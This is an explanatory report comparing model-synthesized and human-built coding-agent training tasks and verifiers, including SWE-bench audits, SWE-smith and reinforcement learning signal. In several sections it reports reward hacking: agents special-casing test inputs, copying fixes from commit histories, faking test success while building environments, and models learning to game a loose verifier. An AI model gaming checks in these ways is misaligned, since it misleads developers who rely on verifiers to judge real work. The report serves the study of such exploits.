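# Training tasks and verifiers made by language models, compared with human-built ones

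## What a training task consists of and how its quality is measured

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to open files, run commands, edit code and submit changes to software. Developers train such agents largely through practice tasks, in which the model is given software with something wrong or missing and an automatic check decides whether its attempt to fix it succeeded. People used to supply every part of these tasks, often unknowingly, because much of the material came from bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in public code. Language models now write some or all of it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports roughly 800,000 tasks, some based on real code changes and others on bugs that a pipeline inserted. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), developers trained a model to construct tasks, rewarding it for the tasks' difficulty and correctness.

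Whether such tasks are as good as human-built ones depends on which part a model wrote, and on what "good" means.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a small open-source calendar library has a function that counts the days between two dates. For 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024, it returns 365, but the right answer is 366 because the span includes a leap day.

Turning this into a training task requires the *installed repository*, which is the library's code from before the repair and everything it depends on, usually inside a container (a sealed, reproducible copy of a working system). That code contains the *defect*, in this case a line that gives every year 365 days. The *problem statement* is the text the agent reads, perhaps a user's complaint about the two dates above. The *tests*, which together form the verifier, are of two kinds. A fail-to-pass test calls the function on those dates and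 checks that it returns 366, so it fails on the broken code and passes after a correct repair. Pass-to-pass tests cover what already worked, so a repair that breaks something else also fails. The agent sees neither the tests nor the *reference fix*, which is the change the maintainers made.

The reference fix mainly serves to check the task itself. The tests must pass with the fix and fail without it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that applies this check, along with filters for popularity and code quality, to about 236,000 commits (recorded code changes) and keeps 30,000 to 60,000 of them.

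"Synthesized" can apply to any of the five parts separately. A program can plant the defect in healthy code and leave the maintainers' own tests in place. A model can write the problem statement for a bug that a person made, write tests for a person's fix, or only install the repository. The field uses the term loosely. The Laguna pipeline's environments are called synthetic, although people wrote the statement, the code, the tests and the fix, and only the assembly is automatic. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at the other extreme, built at the Allen Institute for AI, in which a model makes some change to a repository and then writes the request that would have called for it. The method uses no tests, and a later attempt counts as verified to the extent that it reproduces the changed lines.

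### Two ways to train on a task

In fine-tuning on successful trajectories, a strong teacher model attempts the tasks, the verifier filters out the failures, and a student model is trained to imitate the remaining attempts. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt's thoughts, actions and results. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, without a teacher, and the verifier's score serves as the reward. The Laguna tasks are used for both methods. Shen and colleagues write that the teacher's ability largely limits the student's, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit but improves a model slowly or not at all if the model starts out too weak to succeed.

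That last condition has a precise form in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the model tries the calendar bug eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. Training then makes attempts like the passes more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

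If a model passes with probability *p*, the variance of its reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is one half. *Prompt replay* (2026) derives from this that the learning signal peaks at a solve rate of 50% in the version of the method that skips the division by the standard deviation. The division flattens the curve but leaves both ends at zero. A group is useless for training if all *G* attempts receive the same reward, and *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the chance of this as *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For groups of eight, the chance is under 1% at a solve rate of one half, 17% at one fifth, and 66% at one twentieth.

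Experimental results agree with the algebra. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small model on 190 mathematics problems that it had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The advantage signal vanished, leaving mostly the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The usual remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to draw more tasks than needed and discard those with a pass rate of 0 or 1. Adding this step, the last of several changes to that system, raised its score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

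A solve rate depends on both the task and the model, so a task that is useless for training one model may be useful for training a stronger one. Self-play systems use this by rewarding a task's proposer according to how often the solver succeeds. Fine-tuning is less sensitive to tasks being too easy, since a task that the teacher always solves still yields trajectories to imitate.

### Difficulty and diversity

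Tasks can be compared on five measures: difficulty, diversity, verifier accuracy, resistance to exploits, and training value. Each measure can mislead, and some are less developed than others. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), found established ways of checking correctness but little work on how to evaluate diversity or complexity.

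Difficulty usually means a low solve rate for some named model, but a broken task also has a low solve rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured how often this happens in SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from real GitHub issues, with statements and tests that people wrote. Two language models rated every assertion (each condition a test imposes) in the fail-to-pass tests. A suspect assertion counted as faulty only if the tests then rejected an alternative fix that a model had written from the problem statement and considered a reasonable reading of it. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

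Language models still judged what counted as a reasonable fix, which is a weakness, but labels that human annotators had made for a separate study show a similar contrast, 61% against 21%. One task, from the moto library, had seemed hard only because its problem statement left out a requirement. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence stating that requirement, the task went from zero passes in eight attempts to seven.

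Diversity is easy to count by repository, kind of defect, or size of the edit a repair needs, but the result is hard to interpret because these counts can disagree. For example, five thousand swapped plus and minus signs across a hundred repositories are varied by repository but not by kind of defect or edit size. The Laguna pipeline can keep a single task per repository to enforce variety. Whether that helps depends on what the agent is for. Shen and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 trajectories from Django, a web framework, and it matched its teacher on Django problems at about 51%. A model trained on 16,000 general trajectories did not reach that level.

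### Verifier accuracy

A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). In the calendar library, a careless patch might add one day whenever the second date falls in a leap year. It would pass the fail-to-pass test, since it returns 366 for the two March dates, but it would also count 32 days from 1 January to 1 February 2024 instead of 31. Unless another test covers that error, the verifier falsely accepts the patch. A false rejection would occur if the reference fix introduced a private helper function and the test called it by name, because every correct repair without that function would fail.

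Both happen in real tasks. One SWE-Gym task from pandas, a data-analysis library, is to add a warning that a certain kind of input will lose support. The task description does not give the wording, but the hidden test passes only if the warning contains the maintainers' exact text. In one training group that Zhang and colleagues examined, all eight attempts added the warning. The two that reproduced the maintainers' sentence passed, and four others failed on the wording alone. Reinforcement learning on that group rewards a model for guessing or remembering the maintainers' wording.

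The two-sided check catches none of this. It shows that one correct fix can earn the reward, but doesn't test whether the verifier judges other fixes correctly. Measuring accuracy properly takes a better judge than the verifier. If such a judge were easy to run, it would be used as the verifier, so audits take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues judged the assertions in 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. The true share may be somewhat lower, because when two of the researchers reviewed 45 suspect assertions without seeing the earlier verdicts, they both judged only 33 to be faulty.

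An error rate that sounds small can do a lot of damage on hard tasks. Take a solver that is right 20% of the time and a verifier that errs 10% of the time in each direction. Of all attempts, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 are right and accepted, and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 are wrong and accepted. The wrong share of the rewarded attempts is therefore 0.08 / (0.18 + 0.08), about 31%. The same verifier at other solve rates gives:

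| Solver is right | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.050 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.180 | 0.080 | 31% |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.095 | 68% |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.099 | 92% |

Nearly all of this comes from false acceptance. Removing false rejections altogether would only lower the 68% to 66%. The false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2% to bring the figure back down to 31%. Hard tasks therefore need better verifiers than easy ones, but they may well get worse ones, because Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect test coverage to decline as programming problems become harder.

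The calculation assumes that the verifier errs at the same rate on every task and every attempt. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in their model but acknowledge that real errors depend on what an answer contains. The SWE-Gym audit also suggests that the error rate isn't constant. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests of audited tasks, 26% were demonstrably wrong. That share stayed between 19% and 36% however often the model solved the task, whereas a constant error rate would make it rise much more steeply as tasks got harder. The 26% is a minimum, because it counts only patches that visibly broke something that used to work, and another 37% remained undetermined.

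How much harm it does to reward wrong attempts depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning also uses the unrewarded attempts, and an even larger share of those are wrong. Rad and colleagues show that when the verifier's errors are random, the direction of learning depends only on the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, this difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is positive at any solve rate, so the model should still improve, but more slowly.

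Fine-tuning has no such protection, because the student model imitates whatever got through. Shen and colleagues varied how much overlap with the target patch they required, from complete to none, and found that models trained on up to 7,400 trajectories performed about equally well. This is surprising, since a 68% wrong share would be expected to hurt fine-tuning badly. However, the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), which is weak evidence that the sets are equally good. The researchers suspect that failed attempts still demonstrate useful skills, such as finding the right file, and that verification may start to matter once a model has learned those skills.

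### Resistance to exploits

An exploit is a way to pass the verifier without doing the task. For the calendar bug, an agent could special-case the two dates in the complaint, or look up the fix in the repository's later history if that history is still in the container. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed the history after the starting commit.

An exploit is a false acceptance that a model can learn to repeat, so the verifier's error rate can rise during training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by deliberately corrupting the verifier on arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors, and systematic false rejections that the model could learn to avoid, slowed training but led to similar final performance. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 and progress stalled.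 When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an arbitrary number at the end, and true accuracy fell to near zero. The initial error rate did not predict which of these outcomes would occur. The experiments used small models and planted loopholes in arithmetic problems, so they provide little evidence about how common such loopholes are in coding tasks. The result does weaken the case for judging a verifier by its average accuracy before training.

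Agents that *build* tasks can also cheat. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* mentions agents that exploited superficial shortcuts in verification while setting up environments, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check that test commands do not fake success or hide failures. Developers can screen only for tricks that they have thought of or that the agents they tested have found, so a task that one agent did not exploit may still be exploitable by a stronger one.

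### Training value

The most direct way to measure the quality of training tasks is to train a model on them and test it on other tasks, commonly SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues. The comparison is fair only if the base model, the teacher, the number of trajectories and the scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools) are all the same, and most published scores differ in several of these. Scores also depend on how much text the model can process at once during the test. Doubling that amount raised the score of one model trained by Shen and colleagues from 49.5% to 54.2%, with no change in its training.

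The same training data can look valuable or nearly worthless depending on the base model. Training on trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of planted bugs, brought an older Qwen model to 32.6% but raised its successor only from 24.4% to about 25%. Scores also vary by chance. Across 78 experimental conditions with three runs each, Shen and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.5 and 3 points, about the size of the improvements that papers in this field typically report.

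Zhang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with reinforcement learning. They built sets of 512 tasks, matched in difficulty, and trained the same model on each set three times. Training on audited tasks led to higher scores than training on the originals, by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder related benchmark. In another set, they took the usual shortcut of replacing the never-solved tasks with easier ones. Training on that set produced the highest reward, but benchmark scores were on average no better than with the originals, so training reward is a poor guide to task quality.

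Benchmark scores can also miss improvements in a model's patches, because the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong ones. In a further set, Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the false acceptances, and the benchmark scores did not detectably change. The models may have learned nothing from the stricter tests, or they may have learned to write fewer wrong patches without their scores changing.

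## SWE-bench and its successors: how sound human-built tasks are

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind most of the scores in this field, consists of human-built tasks, as do the training collections that synthesized tasks are compared with. Most of the public collections follow the method that the original SWE-bench introduced in 2023. People wrote the code, issue reports and tests in these collections for other purposes, and several audits have measured how often this leads to bad grading.

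### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

SWE-bench builds each task from a *pull request*, a code change that a programmer submits to a project on GitHub for the maintainers to review and, if they approve, merge. It uses only merged pull requests that resolved a reported issue and came with tests. The text of the issue becomes the problem statement, and the agent works in the repository as it was before the pull request. The pull request's changes to test files go to the verifier, and its other changes are the reference fix. Running the tests before and after the fix shows which are fail-to-pass and which are pass-to-pass. SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects.

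This method takes little work because nobody has to write anything new, and the problems are ones that real users had. The tests are the weak point. Maintainers write a test to confirm that one particular change works, so the test may depend on details of that change. They also read the code before merging it, so the test doesn't have to catch every mistake. When a benchmark uses only that test to grade someone else's code, it can reject correct code that differs in those details and accept code with mistakes the test misses. OpenAI adds in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that contributors and maintainers often discuss a change at length, so the issue, the merged code and the tests do not always describe the same task.

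A SWE-bench task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, has the same fault as the pandas task in the previous section. A user reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting, but the test passes only if the solution gives the maintainers' exact warning that the setting is being retired. OpenAI noted in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that guessing this warning correctly would be nearly impossible.

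### SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Gym and SWE-bench Pro

To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the statement was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague statements and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that passed.

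OpenAI acknowledges that this rule probably removed some sound tasks, so 61.1% is probably too high, but it is close to the 55% that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym by a very different method. Without screening, about half of the tasks made this way may have tests that reject correct solutions. GPT-4o solved 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the screened one. Average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the screening did more than select easy tasks.

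SWE-bench was of little use for reinforcement learning because the roughly 19,000 tasks in its separate training portion have no installed environments, so a model cannot run the code or receive a score. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) used SWE-bench's script to extract 64,689 tasks from 358 projects, then chose 11 projects that SWE-bench does not include and configured their environments partly by hand. This took about 200 hours of human work, or five minutes for each of the 2,438 tasks in the final set. To validate a task, they checked that the reference fix passed more tests than the original code did. They do not describe any screening for vague task statements or unfair tests like the one OpenAI carried out. Nearly a third of the tasks come from one project, pandas.

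It was nevertheless useful for training. Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be a harder benchmark that models were less likely to have seen in training. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held back, and 276 come from start-ups' private code. The builders took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences because they expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. They also excluded fixes of only a few lines.

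These tasks took much more human work than the earlier ones. Engineers built the environments, and reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad. Writers revised the problem statements and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. Where a test calls a new function or class by name, the task gives the agent that name. These additions are meant to reduce false rejections. The best model Deng and colleagues tested solved 43.6% of the public tasks. On the start-ups' code, where they tested a partly different set of models, the best score was 17.8%.

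| Collection | Tasks | Projects | Size of reference fix | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 12 | 33 lines in 1.7 files on average | None of individual tasks |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | One or two lines in 161 of the tasks | Three developers rated each task |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | 70 lines in 2.5 files on average | Set-up of environments |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 41 | 107 lines in 4.1 files on average | Revision of statements, review of tests |

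### Tests that reject correct solutions

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 26 they checked for behaviour that the task statement did not ask for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

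One task, from the code checker pylint, requires diagrams that take account of type annotations. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which does not appear in the task statement, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, comes from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the statement describes only one of the three issues that the tests cover.

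The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that models often failed, and an unfair test is one reason for failing. The 82 faulty tasks mean that at least 16% of the 500 are faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had earlier estimated. Nobody audited the other 362 tasks, though tests that models usually pass probably reject fewer correct solutions.

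If the 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. But some models solve such tasks, apparently with the help of memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require an "edit_only" parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later Django version. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

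A smaller check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found less false rejection. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests of 27 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They found valid patches on only one task, but with so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers also judged whole patches rather than tests, and a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults that make it unacceptable.

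In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task in its environment and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

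The 30% for SWE-bench Pro and the 16% for SWE-bench Verified are not directly comparable, because the Pro audit started from all the public tasks and also counted tests that are too lenient. Without the tasks whose main fault was leniency, the share of faulty Pro tasks is 23% in one review and 25% in the other. OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found a similar share of unsolvable tasks, 15% to 24%. Hand-written requirements and lists of names evidently did not solve the problem.

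### Tests that accept wrong solutions

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified rated only whether problem statements were vague and whether tests rejected valid solutions. They could mention overly lenient tests in a free-text field but did not rate them, so such tests could easily get through.

SWE-bench is lenient partly because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on 877 patches by three agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference fix passes, because they had broken something else in the project.

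Wang and colleagues then looked for errors that no existing test catches. They had a language model write tests on which the agent's patch and the reference fix give different results, and found such tests for 29.6% of the patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not settle the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy bug that produced false error messages about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six points. The true share could be considerably higher because so many cases were unsettled.

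Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had GPT-5 write extra tests for the code around each fix. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and whenever one passed the tests, it wrote another test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 previously accepted patches from 30 leading agents. An earlier set of model-written tests, UTBoost, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the measured rate of wrongly accepted patches depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are. With the new tests, the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by a similar amount on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, so that benchmark's harder tasks did not have stricter tests.

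The 20% may be too high, because the model-written tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference fix, and corrected them by hand before calculating the 20%. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15% of the total.

Some of the remaining tests are also debatable. One Django issue asks for a different way of passing a password to a database program. A new test for it supplies a password that is not text, and 25 patches fail because they do not convert the password first. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so one could equally fault the test for checking something nobody requested. The experiment gives mixed evidence about model-written verifiers. GPT-5 found many gaps that people had left, but its tests were too strict for about a tenth of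 the tasks.

A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches for METR without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that had actually been merged. Many of their objections concerned style and code quality, so the figure does not measure how often tests accept incorrect patches. It does show that a reward based only on tests leaves out much of what maintainers look for.

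### What commissioned tasks cost

AI companies also pay specialist firms to build training tasks. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, gathered information from 18 people at such firms and at AI developers. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare, and exclusive rights multiply the price of a deal by four or five. At the usual prices, a collection the size of SWE-Gym would cost between about $0.5 million and $5 million, which helps explain the interest in having models build tasks instead.

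A bad task can waste more than its purchase price, because training on it also uses computing. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's estimate that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Their interviewees most consistently asked for tasks that resist exploits, and one founder said that achieving this takes many rounds of revision.

Buyers also want tasks that are hard but possible. Several interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that no model solves may be broken. But if the verifier is lenient, most accepted attempts at such low solve rates may be wrong, as the earlier calculation showed, so a single accepted attempt does not show that the task can be solved. For tasks that models never solve, one founder mentioned a better check, having a second person solve the task blind.

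The main obstacle to producing more tasks is quality control. Interviewees said that experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and one researcher asked how a buyer can be sure contractors are "not just using LLMs". Some tasks sold as human-built may be partly written by language models. The interviewees gave opinions but no measured error rates, so the interviews do not show whether commissioned tasks are sounder than those taken from GitHub.

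### How much a score on SWE-bench Verified can show

Because SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, chance alone can produce sizeable differences in score between models trained on different sets of tasks. Suppose two models get different results on 100 of the 500. If the models are equally good, each of those 100 is like a coin toss, and the difference in the number solved has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. A gap of up to 4 points would then be unremarkable. Published scores may also cover different tasks, since Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results use only the 484 that it could validate on its own systems.

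Grading errors affect some models' scores more than others, so they can change the ranking. The leading agent in the study by Yu and colleagues was 1.4 points ahead of the next one on the original tests and 3.2 points behind it on the stricter ones. These agents used different models and scaffolds. Two models trained from the same base would probably make more similar mistakes, so the distortion may be smaller in a careful training comparison. Repeating the evaluation does not remove the distortion, because the lenient tests accept the same kinds of wrong patch each time.

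The benchmark may also favour models trained on tasks that resemble it. SWE-Gym was built with SWE-bench's extraction script, so a model trained on it practises passing the same kind of tests, which can include guessing the names and wording that maintainers prefer. Some of the model's improvement could come from getting better at passing such tests rather than at repairing software. A model trained on synthesized tasks with a different kind of verifier would get less of this practice and might score lower for that reason alone.

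Large effects can still be detected despite these problems. Pan and colleagues gained 13.6 points by training on SWE-Gym, far more than chance would explain, although grading errors may have affected the exact size of the gain. If one set of training tasks leads another by two points, with one training run for each, that is not enough to say which set is better.

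## SWE-smith: bugs planted in working repositories

SWE-bench-style tasks take a lot of work to build, mainly because each one starts from a different old version of a project, which somebody has to get running again. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead installed one recent version of each project and introduced hundreds of different bugs into it. This gave them 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects, about twenty times as many tasks as SWE-Gym.

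People wrote the code in these tasks and the tests that check it. A language model or a simple program adds the bugs, and a model writes the bug reports. SWE-smith is therefore evidence about how well planted bugs and invented bug reports can replace real ones, but not about how well models write tests.

### From a working project to a task

Yang and colleagues began with the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages. They dropped packages with fewer than 1,000 GitHub stars, along with the 12 projects used in SWE-bench. For each remaining project, an agent tried to install the latest version and run its tests. One of the researchers then read the agent's log, picked out the relevant commands, and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed. He gave up on 17 projects at this stage.

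All tasks from the same project share one container, so the whole collection takes up less than 300 gigabytes. SWE-Gym needs about six terabytes for its 2,438 tasks.

The remaining steps are automatic. A model or program generates a change to the code, and the pipeline applies it and runs the project's tests. If at least one test that used to pass now fails, the change becomes a task. The tests it broke are the fail-to-pass tests, the others are the pass-to-pass tests, and undoing the change is the reference fix.

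A model then writes the problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue. Its prompt contains the change, the code of one broken test, the output of the test run, and a randomly chosen problem statement from SWE-bench Verified to imitate. The new statement is supposed to include code that reproduces the fault, without naming the test or explaining the cause. A student model trained on these tasks therefore practises on bug reports that resemble those in the benchmark later used to test it. This may make the tasks look somewhat more useful than they would be for other work, although the imitation doesn't reveal any of the benchmark's solutions.

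### Five ways to plant a bug

The calendar library from the first section, with its leap-year bug already repaired, can illustrate all five methods.

In *LM Modify*, a model reads the function that counts days and adds a subtle bug. The prompt includes three suggestions drawn at random from a list, such as shifting the boundary of a loop by one. The model might change a comparison so that the function skips 29 February. The researchers had to forbid comments pointing out the bug, because the model otherwise tended to write them.

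In *LM Rewrite*, the model gets a file with one function's body removed and has to rewrite the function from its name, inputs and description. The model isn't told to add a bug, and the result becomes a task only if the model makes a mistake that a test catches, such as ignoring leap years.

A program creates *procedural* bugs without a model by applying one of 13 kinds of change, such as deleting a condition, swapping the two branches of an if-else statement, or turning a plus into a minus. Here it could delete the condition that checks for leap years.

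In *PR Mirror*, a model undoes an old pull request in the current code, which restores a bug the project really had. In the leap-year example, it would remove the maintainers' repair. A model is needed because the surrounding code has usually changed too much for a program to reverse the old edit. To test the method, Yang and colleagues tried to recreate 100 SWE-bench tasks from Django. They succeeded with 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same tests as the originals.

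*Combine* merges several bugs from the same file or nearby files that have already passed the check. The agent might have to fix both the leap-year calculation and the function that numbers weeks.

| Bug type | Source of the defect | Share of candidates that became tasks | Tasks | Cost per candidate | Median number of tests broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Modify | Model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38 cents | 4 |
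| LM Rewrite | Model's honest attempt at the function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93 cents | 4 |
| Procedural | Program | 40.2% | 15,641 | None | 7 |
| PR Mirror | Model undoing a past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53 cents | 3 |
| Combine | Program merging earlier bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | None | 15 |

A candidate can fail because the change does no harm or because no test detects the harm. LM Modify has a higher yield than LM Rewrite because the model is told to introduce a bug. Combine almost always produces a task because each of the bugs it combines has already broken a test. Among the procedural changes, swapping the branches of an if-else statement produced a task 49% of the time, but reordering the functions in a class did so only 2% of the time because their order rarely matters in Python.

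The check also limits planted bugs to code that has tests, but they can still break most of a project's tests. In the web framework Flask, the 11 SWE-bench tasks break 15 of 207 tests, or 7%. Using only LM Modify, Yang and colleagues made 267 tasks that together break 422 of the 474 tests in a later version, or 89%. They explain that most tests in a well-run project protect behaviour that was already correct, and maintainers rarely merge a change that breaks it. Real bug reports therefore give an agent little practice with most of the code.

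The kinds of bug are less varied. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, had a model sort the bugs in several collections into ten categories. They found that SWE-smith had a heavy share of logic errors, such as wrong conditions, and too few bugs that arise between parts of a large program, such as one function calling another with the wrong arguments. One would expect this, since most of SWE-smith's bugs come from editing a single function.

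### What the tasks cost

Yang and colleagues report that the collection took about $1,360 and 20 hours of one researcher's time to build. They spent $1,000 on having models write bugs, $160 on the agent that installed the projects, and $200 on problem statements. Specialist firms usually charge more than $200 for a single task (see the previous section). SWE-smith took less than two seconds of human work per task, compared with about five minutes for SWE-Gym.

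The $1,360 is a little misleading because the $200 it includes for problem statements covered only 10,000 tasks. Statements for the other 40,000 would add about $1,000 at the stated price of about 2.5 cents each, but the total would still be only about five cents per task.

At these prices, running models on the tasks costs far more than making them. To collect training data, the researchers ran teacher models on the tasks, with 17,906 runs across 8,686 of them and a spending limit of $2 per run. Even if the average run cost only $0.20, the runs would have cost more in total than making the whole collection.

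### Human-written tests that the agent can read

The verifier is the project's whole test suite, so it should also catch patches that break other parts of the project. SWE-bench accepts some of these patches.

The problem statement may also fit the tests better than in SWE-bench, because the model that writes it is given the code of a failing test and can describe what that test requires. But the model receives only one such test, and a typical combined bug breaks 15. Yang and colleagues did not check the statements for vagueness or for hints that give away the solution. They also did not measure how often the tests accept a wrong repair or reject a right one.

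LM Rewrite in particular can count a reasonable reading of an incomplete description as a bug. Suppose the description of the calendar function doesn't say what should happen when the second date comes before the first. The original returns a negative number, and an existing test expects that, but the model's new version raises an error. The pipeline counts the new version as a bug, so the task is fair only if the problem statement mentions the negative number.

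A more basic difference from SWE-bench is that the fail-to-pass tests stay in the repository while the agent works. The agent can run the suite, see what fails, and start its search there. It can also look up the exact warning text or function name a test expects, so it is less likely to lose the reward over a detail it couldn't otherwise have known. But it can also read which inputs the test uses and write code that works only for those.

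Yang and colleagues consider the tasks unsuitable for evaluating models, partly for this reason, and suggest deleting the fail-to-pass tests as a simple remedy. The likely drawback for training is that some successful trajectories show an agent working backwards from a test it would not have on SWE-bench Verified.

Filtering by the tests did help. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on between 100 and 1,600 trajectories, chosen either at random or only from the successful ones, and the successful ones gave better scores. Shen and colleagues found no clear benefit from filtering, but they filtered by similarity to a known patch and trained a different model, so the results don't directly conflict.

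### How difficult the bugs are

The developers OpenAI hired to screen SWE-bench also estimated how long an engineer would need for each of 1,699 tasks. Yang and colleagues used these estimates to train a model that rates a task as easy (up to 15 minutes), medium (up to an hour) or hard, based on the problem statement and the patch. They converted the ratings to 1, 5 and 9 points and averaged the points over samples from each collection.

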